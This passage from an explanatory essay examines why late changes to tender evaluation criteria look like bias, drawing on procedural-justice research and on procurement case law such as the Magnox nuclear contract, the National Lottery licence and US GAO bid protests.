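If expectation matters more than desire, the payroll panel looks somewhat better. Its members have worked with the incumbent for years and may have good grounds for thinking it reliable, so they have some reason to doubt the scoring when it gets 60 for reliability. That doubt justifies recounting the outages for every bidder, but not deciding that reliability matters less than they thought before they saw the score.

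In the 2005 study, rating the criteria first reduced bias among people who did not yet know who the applicant was. Someone drafting a tender often does know, or can guess, so committing to the weightings early may only lock in any favouritism already in them. It also locks in honest mistakes, so a later change by people who do not know whom it will help may sometimes be better than no change.

### From students to expert panels

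Even in the laboratory, researchers can identify bias only in a group. If students on average rate education as more important when the man has it than when the woman does, something about the man is influencing them. But a student who gave education a 9 might have given it the same rating if the woman had it, and nobody can tell because each student assessed only one applicant. A court reviewing one panel's decision on one contract has even less evidence, because it has no second group for comparison.

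Expert panels differ from the participants in these experiments in ways that could make the bias larger or smaller. An experienced buyer's views about what makes a good payroll system may be harder to shift than a student's idea of what a police chief needs, but experience also makes it easier to think of a convincing reason for a shift. Panel members argue with one another, keep records and may have to defend their scores in court, whereas the participants mostly judged a short file and had nothing at stake. However, panel members may also have worked with an applicant for years and dread the disruption of replacing them, which was not true of anyone in the experiments.

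Higher stakes probably do not remove this bias. Ebersole's participants included parents who had already put their children in day care or kept them at home, and people who only expected to face that choice. The two groups were about equally inclined to reject the method that contradicted their beliefs. However, child care is more personal than a payroll contract, and these parents had no decision to make.

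The biggest gap in this evidence is that nearly all of these experiments tested preferences based on the sex or race of an invented applicant, partly because a name is easy to swap. Attitudes to both have changed since 2005, and participants now know that researchers are interested in them. Preferring a familiar supplier doesn't carry the stigma of sex or race bias, so an evaluator has less reason to hide that preference or overcorrect for it. It could therefore be stronger in practice than anything in the retest, but showing this would require an experiment with incumbents and rivals.

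## Why do people read a late change as bias?

A losing bidder has no comparison group like those in the hiring experiments and can't see the panel's motives, so it judges the procedure instead. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes people accept a procedure when the outcome goes against them. A late revision does poorly on several of these factors, even if the panel is honest and the new rule is better.

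### Control over the case, and six rules

The research began with John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. Diamond and Zeisel explain in *Book Review* that the pair's 1975 book, *Procedural Justice*, used laboratory experiments to compare Anglo-American trials, in which each side presents its own case, with continental European ones, in which the court does more of the investigating. Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence before a decision, from decision control, a say in the decision itself. Participants tended to find the Anglo-American procedure fairer, which suggests that people will let someone else decide if they can present their own case.

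The rival chose the evidence in its bid to suit the published rules. It paid for quality because the notice set a pass mark of 70. If the mark had been 65, it might have offered a cheaper system that scored 66. By lowering the mark after bids closed, the panel made some of the rival's evidence worthless when it was too late to change the bid. This harmed the rival even if nobody on the panel had a favourite.

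Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, proposed six rules people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. The payroll panel followed some of these rules and broke others.

| Rule | What makes a procedure fair | The panel lowers the pass mark from 70 to 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same standard for everyone, throughout | Every bid faces the new mark, but the firms wrote their bids for the old one |
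| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions | The panel wanted the incumbent and knew its score |
| Accuracy | Good information | An improvement, if the 70 came from a hospital contract |
| Correctability | A way to put wrong decisions right | The panel fixed its own mistake, but the rival had no chance to contest the fix |
| Representativeness | Attention to everyone affected | Nobody spoke for firms that saw the 70 and didn't bid |
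| Ethicality | Ordinary moral standards, such as honesty | Depends mostly on whether the panel tells the bidders |

If the 70 was a copying error, the panel can be consistent or accurate but not both. Leventhal expected people to weigh the rules differently in different situations. The incumbent will probably care most about accuracy and the rival about consistency, much as evaluators in some of the hiring experiments valued whatever their favourite candidate had. Both firms could be sincere. This prediction about their priorities is a guess based on Leventhal's theory, which doesn't specify who will stress which rule.

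People also change their idea of fairness once they know how things turned out. Someone might think it fair to give two people equal chances of winning a prize, then want to compensate the one who loses. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues found that this was the most common pattern: people chose equal chances before the result was known and a fair outcome afterwards. The researchers also tested whether people planned for the switch or wanted to stop themselves from making it. They concluded that most people were consistent by their own standards, because they were applying a simple rule of fairness to whatever situation they faced. An evaluator could change a pass mark in the same way, without meaning to favour anyone. But it would still look to a bidder who relied on the original mark as if the panel had dropped a principle when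 it became inconvenient.

Tom Tyler, another psychologist, linked fair procedures to perceived legitimacy. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. People who felt that the authorities had treated them fairly were also more likely to think them legitimate. The study relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, but it gives authorities a practical reason to care about procedure, because people may accept a decision they think legitimate without being forced to.

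Neutrality is one of the beliefs that support legitimacy in this research. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) define it as the belief that decisions rest on a full, open and accurate assessment of the facts. A panel that quietly corrects a wrong pass mark may be accurate, but it isn't open, and bidders who find out later have little reason to trust that the correction was accurate.

### Why the loser minds more

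*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) found across 45 separate samples that fair procedure had more effect on people's reactions when the outcome was bad. The combination of a bad outcome and an unfair procedure produced especially negative reactions. In an invented example, bidders rate their trust in a council out of ten. Winners give it 8 after a fair procedure and 7 after an unfair one, while losers give it 6 and 2. Fair procedure therefore raises trust by one point among winners and four among losers.

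The studies covered situations such as layoffs, pay freezes, arbitration hearings and job applications. In one laboratory experiment, some participants were underpaid for a clerical task. The underpaid participants stole the most when the method of judging their work was also invalid or the experimenter was insensitive. A survey of 1,100 employees of an American bank found a similar pattern in how committed they felt to the company. Most of the samples were American, but the pattern also appeared in one German, two Hong Kong and four Dutch samples.

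Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect, because the studies measured such different things, from theft to job performance. Their review is therefore good evidence that the pattern recurs, but not of how large it is. Some earlier researchers had never checked for the pattern, and nobody knows whether their data would have shown it. The main exception was that the pattern sometimes reversed when people rated themselves, which makes sense because people who lose a fair contest have nobody else to blame.

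Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory, one of the explanations in the review, fits late revisions particularly well. According to Folger, people resent a bad outcome most when they can easily imagine a better one that they would have had if the decision-maker had behaved properly. Most losing bidders may suspect that a fairer panel would have scored them higher, but they can't name the score. The payroll rival, by contrast, knows that under the pass mark of 70, which the panel published in advance and then changed, the incumbent would have failed and the contract would have gone elsewhere, quite possibly to the rival itself.

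This may explain why a late change to a rule causes more anger than harsh scoring that harms a bidder just as much. Nobody seems to have tested that comparison directly, but a test would be useful because a council that wanted to favour the incumbent could either change the rule or score rivals harshly.

### What an explanation can do

The best-known field evidence on explanations concerns pay. Greenberg (1990) measured employee theft at three manufacturing plants owned by the same company. Two of the plants cut wages by 15% for ten weeks after losing contracts. At one, managers spent about an hour and a half explaining the cut, showing the figures, expressing regret and taking questions. At the other, they announced it briefly. Theft rose at both plants, but less where managers had explained the cut fully, and fell back when normal pay returned.

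With only one plant for each treatment, some of the difference could be due to the plants. The longer meeting also combined information with sympathy, so the study can't show which of them worked. But Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To Justify or Excuse?*, pooled 54 samples and also found that explanations made people see decisions as fairer and respond to them better, particularly after a bad outcome. Excuses worked better than justifications. An excuse is a claim that circumstances forced the decision ("we lost the contracts"), while a justification is a claim that the decision-maker had a choice and made the right one.

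A panel that changes a pass mark can usually offer only a justification, because nothing forced the change. It could have kept the mark at 70 or cancelled the tender instead of moving to 65. It must also explain itself to a rival that has lost to a competitor and suspects the panel. Greenberg's managers mostly avoided this difficulty, because their workers could see that everyone at the plant had lost the same share of pay and that the cut favoured none of them over the others. If the panel says only that 70 was "disproportionate", the rival learns nothing it can check. Showing the rival the hospital document from which somebody copied the figure would help far more than a longer apology.

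### When the change helps you

People are less troubled by biased rules when they win. TheScienceBreaker's *It's not just how the game is played* describes an experiment in which about 1,000 people recruited online played seven rounds of a card game. Everyone received $2.50 and the winner another $5. In one version, players swapped cards at random between rounds, while in another the winner of the last round gave up weak cards and the loser gave up strong ones. Winners were generally more likely to think the game was fair, even when the rules favoured them most.

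But some people who benefit from an unfair procedure do seem to notice. One chapter of a University of East Anglia thesis, *Essays on search behaviour and procedural fairness*, reports an experiment in which people could take from each other. They were more willing to accept inequality that came from a fair procedure. An unfair procedure made the disadvantaged players more likely to take and, surprisingly, the advantaged ones too. Taking more increased their advantage, so they weren't objecting to it. Perhaps they felt that unfair rules freed them from ordinary restraint.

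Together, these results suggest that the incumbent won't complain about the lower pass mark and may sincerely believe it was fair. Its approval is therefore poor evidence that the change was legitimate. For the same reason, the rival's anger is not much better as evidence of bias.

However, none of these players saw an authority change the rules halfway through, and experiments of that kind seem to be rare. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution* offers a suitable model. In that experiment, 111 male students believed they were charged with wrongdoing that they knew they had not committed. The researchers varied how fair the trial seemed and whether it ended in acquittal, and asked some students about the trial before the verdict and others afterwards. This design can separate dislike of a procedure from dislike of losing. A version for late revisions would change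 the pass mark for some participants, tell half of them about it before they learned who had won, and compare the answers. Until somebody runs that experiment, the claim that people read late changes as bias rests mainly on theory and on results from related questions.

Surveys about AI companies also mostly measure trust in general. In a 2025 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, for example, 31% of American adults trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier. The question covered all businesses, most of which have never written a safety framework. Measuring how a revised threshold affects trust would take a different design, such as telling a random half of the respondents that a company had changed its threshold after a test. No published survey appears to have done this.

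### How judges decide what an observer would think

To decide whether a decision appears biased, an English judge asks what a fair-minded and informed observer would think, not what the loser or the public thinks. The test took its present form in the House of Lords' *Porter v Magill* (2001), a case about Westminster City Council. In the 1986 elections the council's Conservative majority fell from 26 seats to 4. The council's leader, Dame Shirley Porter, and her colleagues then planned to sell more council homes in eight marginal wards because they believed homeowners were more likely to vote Conservative. They aimed to add 2,200 Conservative supporters in those wards. The auditor, John Magill, certified that three councillors and three officers had caused a loss of about £31 million by wilful misconduct.

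Magill was the one accused of bias. In January 1994, long before he had finished, he announced provisional findings at a televised press conference. The first court to hear the case criticised his florid language and the ring binders on his desk, which displayed his firm's name for the cameras and which a security guard appeared to be protecting. The Independent's *The Westminster Scandal* reported that Lord Hailsham, a former Lord Chancellor and a Conservative, compared Magill to a judge who says halfway through a trial that he is inclined to convict.

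Until then, English judges had asked whether there was a "real danger" of bias and had treated the court as the reasonable person. Australian judges had objected that this approach gave too little weight to how the public would see things. The House of Lords adopted the observer's viewpoint and replaced "real danger" with "real possibility". Lord Hope, who gave the reasoning on this point, had said in an earlier case that the English and Scottish tests would rarely produce different results.

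Magill passed the new test. Lord Hope thought the press conference was an exercise in self-promotion, but Magill had stressed that his findings were provisional, and in his final decision he cleared three people against whom he had provisionally found misconduct. A lower-court judge had accepted that a casual observer might suspect bias, but the test is based on an observer who knows the whole story. The House of Lords gave no weight to Magill's own assurances that he was unbiased, which seems right given that feeling objective was no sign of being objective in the hiring experiments.

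Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence* describes a case in which the House of Lords did find an appearance of bias. In *R (Al-Hasan) v Home Secretary* (2005), a deputy prison governor had to rule on whether the prison's rules allowed an order that prisoners undergo a search. He had been in the room when the governor approved the order, although he had no part in approving it. An observer might think that, because he had sat through the meeting without objecting, he would find it hard to declare the order unlawful later. A panel that sets a pass mark, scores the bids and then rules that its own pass mark was wrong is more involved than he was.

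Judges give politicians more room to hold views before they decide. In *R (Lewis) v Redcar* (2008), the planning dispute mentioned earlier, an opponent argued that majority-party councillors had pushed a leisure centre development through a vote before an election. The Court of Appeal distinguished predisposition (leaning towards an outcome) from predetermination (having a closed mind). The councillors had plainly favoured the development, but the court did not think an observer would conclude that their minds were closed. The Localism Act 2011 later gave councillors further protection by providing that earlier statements of opinion do not by themselves prove a closed mind.

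Wanting to keep the incumbent is predisposition, but lowering the pass mark after the incumbent failed is more worrying because it suggests that the panel would have kept looking until it found a way for the incumbent to win. An observer could ask whether the panel would have made the same change if the rival had scored 68 and the incumbent 74. It might have, if it found the hospital document by chance. If it looked for mistakes only because of the incumbent's score, it probably wouldn't have, even if the mistake it found was real.

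### Is it fair to judge by appearances?

The usual argument for judging by appearances is public confidence. In *Davidson v Scottish Ministers*, the House of Lords said that to keep that confidence, courts must both be impartial and appear impartial. A judge in the case had ruled on whether Scottish courts could make certain orders against ministers. Years earlier, as a government law officer, he had told Parliament that they could not. Nobody needed to show that he was defending his old opinion. He might not have known whether he was, and a test that required proof would miss most unconscious bias. It would also force litigants to accuse a judge of dishonesty when they meant only that someone else should hear the case.

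However, the test can penalise honest correction. Say a clerk finds the hospital document the day after scoring. If the panel corrects the pass mark, it invites a challenge, but if it says nothing, probably nobody will ever know. Judging by appearances therefore gives the panel a reason to keep a rule it knows is wrong, and gives a dishonest panel a reason to prefer changes that outsiders can't see.

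A test based on how a decision looks to an observer may also reward suspicion, if bidders who expect the worst can overturn decisions that more trusting ones would accept. But in *Helow v Secretary of State*, as summarised in New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008), the House of Lords described the observer as neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious. Lord Hope had earlier said in *Porter v Magill* that a complainant's fears help to decide whether to investigate but lose their importance once the court looks at the facts. A rival's anger is therefore not enough to win a challenge, and a dated document in the file should count in the panel's favour.

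How reassuring that is depends on how closely the observer resembles real people. Groves calls the observer a fiction, and judges do not check their conclusions against surveys of public opinion. Lord Hailsham knew more about fair trials than almost anybody, but Magill's press conference still alarmed him, though the people under investigation were from his own party. The court may well have been right that Magill had an open mind, but that doesn't mean the public thought so, and public confidence was supposed to be the reason for judging by appearances.

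Because the test requires only a real possibility of bias, it will also overturn some decisions by people who were probably honest. With the invented figures used earlier, three changes in a row that favour the same side leave a 43% chance that the reviser was motivated, which most observers would call a real possibility. Overturning some honest decisions is usually acceptable in a trial, since another judge can hear the case under the same law. Replacing the payroll panel would do less good, because the new members would still have to choose between the 70 that the bidders relied on and the 65 that let the incumbent win.

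## What do procurement rules forbid once bids have been seen?

In procurement cases, courts usually ask whether the authority judged the bids by the rules it had set, and they mostly avoid asking what the panel was thinking. A losing bidder can therefore win without accusing anyone of favouritism or relying on the apparent-bias test.

The leading European case concerned Ireland's asylum translation contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the weightings that the Irish justice department set after bids had closed, but rejected the committee's later decision to move five percentage points from qualifications to working arrangements.

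Ireland pointed out that the committee had changed the weightings only once, before it had evaluated any bid as a group, and had applied the new weightings to every bidder. The Court replied that reading bids individually is already part of the evaluation. The department had encouraged members to carry out a first review using the original weightings, so the later change altered the basis of a review that had already begun.

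Ireland calculated that the same company would have won under the old weightings, but this didn't help its case, since a possible effect on one bidder was enough for a breach. The calculation may also be unreliable, because it applied the old weightings to the final scores. The people who gave those scores had already decided that qualifications mattered a little less, and they may have read the bids with that in mind.

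Another reason the Court was strict is that the European Commission brought the case to establish that Ireland had broken EU law, which doesn't require proof that anyone lost money. A losing bidder who wants compensation normally has to show that it would have won under the proper rules, or at least had a real chance. A late revision can therefore be unlawful but cost the authority very little. In this case, the Court declared a breach and left each side to pay its own legal costs.

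### Sub-weightings and rating scales

Published criteria are rarely detailed enough to score with. If a notice gives 25 marks for "organisation", someone has to divide them between staffing and complaint handling, often after the bids are in. In *ATI EAC* (2005), a case about an Italian passenger transport contract, the Court of Justice allowed evaluators to divide a criterion's marks among its published sub-headings at that stage. The division must not change the published criteria, contain anything that could have affected how firms prepared their bids if they had known about it, or be based on anything likely to discriminate against a bidder.

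*Lianakis* (2008) looked stricter. A Greek town council had listed three criteria: experience, staff and equipment, and ability to meet the deadline. During the evaluation, its committee weighted them 60%, 20% and 20%, and decided to score experience by the value of each firm's past projects. A firm that had known this beforehand might have described its biggest projects instead of its best ones. The Court held that an authority can't apply weightings or sub-criteria that it hasn't disclosed to bidders beforehand.

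The English courts took a more lenient view in *Varney v Hertfordshire County Council* (2011). They read *Lianakis* together with *ATI EAC*, so an undisclosed sub-criterion or sub-weighting was not automatically unlawful. Its lawfulness depended on whether knowing about it could have affected the bids. The Court of Justice used a similar test when it accepted Ireland's first set of weightings, saying they would not have significantly affected how bidders prepared.

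The weakness of this test is that a judge has to guess what companies would have bid under different criteria. In the payroll example, the rival would say that it would have offered a cheaper system if it had known that 65 was enough. The council would say that the rival always sells the expensive one. Neither could prove its claim, so the outcome would depend largely on who had the burden of proof.

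Authorities have more freedom over the scoring method. Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, describes the leading case, *TNS Dimarso* (2016). A Belgian authority had announced that quality and price would carry 50 marks each, then rated quality on an undisclosed scale of high, satisfactory or low. The Court of Justice held that authorities have no general duty to publish their scoring method. In principle they should settle it before opening the bids, but they may do so later for "demonstrable reasons". The method must not alter the published criteria or weightings.

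The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi, wanted a tougher rule. If an authority settled its scoring method after bidding had closed, he would have presumed favouritism unless the authority could prove otherwise. This has the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the only party that knows why it chose the method. But it would also apply to authorities that had only forgotten to write the method down, which may be why the Court preferred a milder rule.

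The Court's condition is hard to enforce because a scoring method can change how much a criterion matters without changing its official weighting. Suppose the notice gives quality half the weight, and two bids deserve 88 and 72 out of 100 for it. If a coarse scale rates both as "high", they get the same quality marks and price alone decides between them. A panel that has read the bids could choose a coarse or a fine scale to favour the firm it prefers.

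### A criterion that nobody met

A Belgian contract for lubricants and detergents shows how easily evaluators can go from interpreting a criterion to changing it after the bids are in. According to TenderWolf's *Annulment of lubricant supply contract award*, the Walloon regional administration offered 30 marks for "eco-responsible" products, defined as products that were made from biomass, came from organic farming, were biodegradable, did not build up in living things and carried an environmental label. A product had to meet all five conditions. The evaluators found that none did, so they decided to be "flexible" and counted any product that met at least one.

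| Bidder | Products counted under the flexible reading | Marks under the flexible reading | Marks under the published definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duray | 26 | 30 | 0 |
| Carmant (the winner) | 25 | 28.85 | 0 |
| Prolub | 8 | 9.23 | 0 |

The criterion as written would not have distinguished between the three firms, but a flexible reading put Prolub about 20 marks behind the other two.

The award was overturned even though the administration had been equally flexible with every bidder. The firms had chosen their products to suit the strict definition, and a firm that had known it needed to meet only one condition might have offered a different range. The administration also left the flexible reading out of its written reasons for the award and acknowledged it only in an email seven weeks later.

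Belgium's highest administrative court, the Council of State, annulled the award in November 2024, almost five years after the administration had made it. The court did not need to decide whether anyone had wanted Carmant to win. The evaluators may only have wanted a criterion they could use. TenderWolf advises authorities in this position to start again with workable criteria. The Walloon administration had already started again once, because all three bids in its first attempt at this part of the contract were irregular, so it probably did not want a third attempt.

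### The Magnox nuclear contract

The most expensive English example is *Energysolutions EU Ltd v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority*, decided by the High Court in 2016. The Authority, a public body, wanted one contractor to take charge of 12 old nuclear sites, including ten Magnox power stations, for up to 14 years. It expected to spend about £4.2 billion in the first seven. A consortium called Cavendish Fluor Partnership beat one formed by Energy Solutions and Bechtel by 86.48% to 85.42%. Energy Solutions already ran the ten power stations.

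Under the NDA's rules, a bid that fell below the threshold on certain requirements would be disqualified. The evaluators seem to have realised how drastic this was only when they began scoring. One of them, Dr Clark, told the court that some threshold requirements had become more important than was perhaps intended, and that he and his colleagues would have found a disqualification "very regrettable". Only four bidders had entered, and the evaluators had been trained to score up if they were in doubt.

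Mr Justice Fraser found that CFP had failed two threshold requirements and should have been disqualified. He concluded that the NDA had avoided this by "fudging" the scores, meaning that it chose an outcome and manipulated the evaluation to reach it. That is very close to a predetermined outcome, although the outcome was only to keep CFP in the contest. Dr Clark's evidence was about reluctance to lose any bidder, and doesn't suggest that he wanted CFP to win.

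The NDA argued that it could "lean against disqualification", and that losing an otherwise good bid over a minor blemish would be disproportionate. The judge answered that the NDA had written the rules itself and had described these requirements as critically important. If some of them were not, he said, it should have noticed when drafting the rules. He cited the Irish translation case in support, and also thought the failures were more than blemishes.

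English courts accept that proportionality matters, but it saves few bids. Fraser discussed *J Leadbitter v Devon County Council* (2009), in which a construction firm omitted its case studies from an online bid and sent them 26 minutes after the deadline. The council rejected the bid and the court upheld the decision. The firm complained that the council had made exceptions for two other bidders, extending the deadline by three hours after one had a power failure and letting the other submit sealed paper copies. But the extended deadline applied to Leadbitter too, and the paper copies had to arrive before it.

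Energy Solutions also challenged many individual scores. Its consortium had proposed fencing off parts of one site, partly to protect wildlife. The evaluators thought this conflicted with the aim of opening the land to the public, and cut the score from 3 to 1 after two of them discussed it. The judge thought it should have been 5. On another project, the consortium lost marks for failing to list two systems as critical, although CFP lost none for the same omission.

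Even if CFP stayed in the competition, the corrected scores put the Energy Solutions consortium ahead by 91.48% to 85.56%. Its score had risen by about six points and CFP's had fallen by about one. Energy Solutions had chosen which scores to challenge and had no reason to challenge any that were too generous to itself, so these one-sided corrections are better evidence that the evaluation was careless than that it was biased. The threshold findings are stronger evidence of bias, because there the judge could see the evaluators reacting to the consequences of an honest score.

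After the judge sent the parties a draft of his judgment, it emerged that Energy Solutions had promised to pay five of its witnesses if its claim succeeded. The NDA asked him to dismiss the case. He refused, and his findings on the thresholds stood. He noted that the case on the thresholds could be made from the bids and the rules, without hearing those witnesses.

According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Energy Solutions v Nuclear Decommissioning Agency*, the court found it extremely worrying that a public authority or its advisers could consider routinely destroying records made during the evaluation. If the NDA had followed its rules, its notes would not have harmed it.

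The NDA settled in 2017, paying Energy Solutions £76.5 million plus £8.5 million in costs, and Bechtel £12.5 million, a total of £97.5 million. It had budgeted £6 million for the whole procurement. Steve Holliday, a former chief executive of National Grid, led a government inquiry into what had gone wrong and published his final report in 2021. Soon after the settlement, the Supreme Court ruled in the same litigation that an authority owes damages only if its breach was sufficiently serious, so an authority that makes a small late change may break the law without owing damages.

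### The lottery's missing discount

The most serious allegation of a late revision in the contest for the UK's fourth National Lottery licence never reached a ruling. In March 2022 the Gambling Commission, which regulates the lottery, chose Allwyn, which scored 87.18%, over Camelot, which scored 85.67%. Camelot had run the lottery since it began in 1994.

The published rules let evaluators take up to 15% off a bidder's business plan mark for risks that affected several parts of the plan. Camelot reportedly alleged that the Commission had dropped this discount. If so, the Commission had changed the scoring method after reading the bids, which could easily have decided the result.

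The High Court's *The New Lottery Company Limited v The Gambling Commission* (2026) gives enough of the scoring to work out how easily. A bidder's total had two parts. Up to 15 marks depended on how small a share of the surplus it wanted to keep, and up to 85 depended on its business plan mark multiplied by its score for money promised to good causes. Allwyn had about 14.87 for the first part and 72.31 for the second, while Camelot had 15 and 70.67. If the evaluators had taken 3% off Allwyn's business plan and nothing off Camelot's, the totals would have been:

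Allwyn = 14.87 + 0.97 × 72.31 = 85.01

Camelot = 15 + 70.67 = 85.67

Allwyn would still have won with a 2% deduction, by less than a tenth of a mark. The Commission scored each business plan relative to the best one, so the exact totals might have differed, but the deduction needed to change the winner is between 2% and 3% in any case.

According to Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's account of the competition, a specialist group of evaluators reviewed the risks that the bidders had listed and decided that colleagues scoring the separate parts of each plan had already taken them into account. At the end of 2021 the group looked for risks that everyone had missed. It found none that qualified for any bidder, so the Commission set the discount at 0% for all of them.

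According to that account, the Commission kept the rule and no bidder met the conditions for a deduction. But dropping the discount and finding no reason to use it produce the same scores, so a losing bidder can't tell from the scores which happened. The group kept two logs recording how it had dealt with each possible risk. These are much better evidence than a later assurance would be, but no court assessed them in a judgment on this point.

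Camelot had the strongest reason to want an answer, and it sued on 31 March 2022. In February 2023 Allwyn, the winning bidder, bought Camelot for about £120 million, and Camelot dropped the case the same month.

The judgment came in separate claims by The New Lottery Company, part of Richard Desmond's Northern & Shell group, which sought more than £1 billion. Its bid had failed 12 pass/fail criteria and would otherwise have scored 57.50%. It dropped its complaint about the risk discount at the closing speeches because it couldn't show that any deduction would have mattered, given a gap of about 30 points. It had already withdrawn its allegations of apparent bias. The judge dismissed all its remaining claims, but no court has decided whether Camelot was right.

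One of those claims was about changing the contract after the award. Procurement rules limit this too, since otherwise an authority could hold a competition for one contract and then sign a very different one. Legal challenges by Camelot and a supplier had helped cut Allwyn's preparation time from 22 months to 16. The Commission later let Allwyn start without all the improvements it had promised, and gave itself the option to extend the ten-year licence by two years. The New Lottery Company argued that these changes were so substantial that the Commission should have held a new competition.

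### Protests in the United States

Companies that lose a bid for a US federal contract can go to court or protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress. The solicitation, the document that invites bids, must state the factors that will decide the award and their relative importance. An agency can't rely on an unstated factor, but GAO lets it consider anything that follows logically from a stated one. If the solicitation lists relevant experience as a factor, the agency can give more credit to a firm that has run the same kind of system.

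GAO is less strict than the Court of Justice about internal rating plans, in which an agency tells its evaluators how to turn strengths and weaknesses into ratings. Departing from the plan doesn't give a losing bidder grounds for a protest if the evaluation is reasonable and follows the solicitation. The Irish committee's first weightings were also an internal document that no bidder had seen. An American agency might have been free to change them, as long as the new ones still matched the importance of each factor stated in the solicitation.

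Departing from an evaluation plan that bidders never saw doesn't mislead them, because they can't have relied on it. But evaluators who have read the bids can still use the departure to favour a bidder. The Court of Justice treats that possibility as enough to forbid the departure, while GAO relies more on checking whether the final judgment was reasonable.

GAO also generally upholds a protest only if the error may have deprived the protester of a real chance of winning. That gives agencies a reason to argue, as Ireland did, that the error didn't change the result, but GAO is wary of this argument. Inside Government Contracts' *Post Hoc Proposal Reevaluation Exacerbates Error in Award Decision* (2016) describes a protest by Delfasco against an Army contract. The Army re-evaluated the bids during the protest and concluded that its mistakes would not have changed the award. GAO took the re-evaluation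 as an admission that the first evaluation was wrong, gave little weight to the Army's conclusion about the award, and upheld the protest.

The principle goes back to *Boeing Sikorsky Aircraft Support*, a 1997 decision in which GAO reasoned that a judgment made in the heat of a dispute may not be fair and considered. GAO similarly gives records made at the time of an evaluation much more weight than statements made in response to a protest. It restated this rule in a decision quoted by Wifcon, a website about federal contracting. The Department of Homeland Security had made an error over a bidder's past performance ratings and insisted after the protest that its evaluators had known the correct ones.

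GAO is more willing to accept a new evaluation if the agency first withdraws the old decision. PubKGroup's *Reevaluation Differed from Initial Evaluation, Why Was GAO Unconcerned?* describes a Defense Intelligence Agency contract that went to Boeing. After CACI, a losing bidder, protested, the agency agreed to evaluate the bids again and reached different findings. CACI wanted the agency to explain the differences, but GAO held that an agency must do so only if the two evaluations are "starkly different", and that these were not. The second evaluation was more favorable to CACI than the first.

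This rule is generous, since the people doing the second evaluation may know the first scores and who has complained. The safeguard is that the loser can protest again. In National Law Review, lawyers who won such a protest warn that agencies can repeat or add to their mistakes when they re-evaluate.

Few protests end in a ruling against the agency. In the 2026 fiscal year, GAO decided 412 cases on their merits and upheld 43 of them, or 10%, down from 14% the year before (National Law Review, *GAO’s FY 2026 Bid Protest Report*). This is the lowest rate in annual reports going back to 2001, according to Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026).

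But protesters got some form of relief in 50% of cases, mostly because agencies backed down before GAO ruled. Agencies have an incentive to back down when they expect to lose, so the 10% is a poor guide to how often they get things wrong. The 50% isn't a reliable measure either, because agencies may also back down to save time, and they don't have to say why.

These figures can't show how often evaluators depart from their criteria. In Crowell & Moring's table, "failure to follow evaluation criteria" was not among GAO's most common reasons for upholding a protest in any of the past ten years. But some of these failures probably appear under other headings. In one of the 2026 cases, the solicitation allowed evaluators to consider performance records more than three years old, and the agency ignored one bidder's older records. GAO counted this as an unreasonable evaluation of past performance.

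None of these procedures is very good at finding deliberate favouritism. In 2001 the Air Force awarded Boeing a contract to modernise C-130 aircraft. Darleen Druyun, the senior official involved, later pleaded guilty to a conflict-of-interest offence and admitted favouring Boeing, which had given jobs to her daughter and future son-in-law. The losing companies protested only after her admissions became public, and GAO upheld their protests in 2005.

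### Starting again

An authority that discovers a bad criterion after reading the bids can lawfully cancel the tender and hold a new one. In *Metalmeccanica Fracasso* (1999), the Court of Justice held that an authority does not need exceptional or especially serious reasons to cancel.

If the payroll council cancels the tender and advertises again with a pass mark of 65, the rival can offer its cheaper system. Firms that stayed away because the pass mark was 70 can also bid, which they could not have done if the council had only rescored the existing bids. The incumbent may still win, but it will have competed against every firm willing to meet the correct pass mark.

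Bidders bear much of the cost of rerunning the competition. Energy Solutions said it had spent about £10 million on its Magnox bid, and The New Lottery Company put its costs at £17 million. Payroll bids are far cheaper, but a small firm may not be able to afford two. The council has to run a second evaluation and may have to extend the old contract in the meantime, which means paying the incumbent whose failure prompted the change.

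If the council has told the losers what the winner charged, they enter a second contest knowing what price to beat, while the winner may know nothing about their prices. *GAO Upholds Protests Of $1.87B Air Force Deal Over Cost Leak* (Lyskawa, October 2026) reports a similar problem within a single contest. The Air Force had disclosed companies' pricing partway through. GAO said it could not conclude that the contest had kept its integrity, and told the Air Force to reconsider the effect of the disclosure.

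Cancelling the tender and starting again does not remove the grounds for suspicion either. The people who write the new criteria have read the first bids, so they know each firm's strengths and can tailor the criteria to them without making any change that counts as late. Bidders can at least respond to the new criteria, but a panel that dislikes the winner could cancel to give its favourite another try.

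An authority that abandons a procurement can still be sued over how it evaluated the bids. In *Amey Highways v West Sussex County Council*, a firm lost a road maintenance contract by a few hundredths of a mark and sued. The council then abandoned the procurement, partly to escape the claim. The High Court held that the council was entitled to do so, but that the firm kept its right to seek damages for any breach in the original evaluation.

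The US Air Force's search for a new combat rescue helicopter shows how long a disputed procurement can last. Boeing won the contract in 2006. GAO then found that the Air Force had used "inconsistent" criteria to judge the lifetime costs of the three bids, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force sought revised proposals and lost another protest before the end of 2007. In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the programme, partly because he doubted that the Air Force needed its own rescue helicopter. The Air Force finally ordered a replacement in 2014 from Sikorsky, one of the losing bidders in 2006.

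## What have public auditors found?

Courts check whether an authority followed its rules, so they may have no breach to act on when the rules let somebody set the scores aside. This is common in grant programmes, where officials score the applications and a minister makes the final choice. Public auditors check how government spends money and report to the legislature. If a minister passes over the highest-scoring applicant, an auditor can still ask why and whether anyone recorded the reason.

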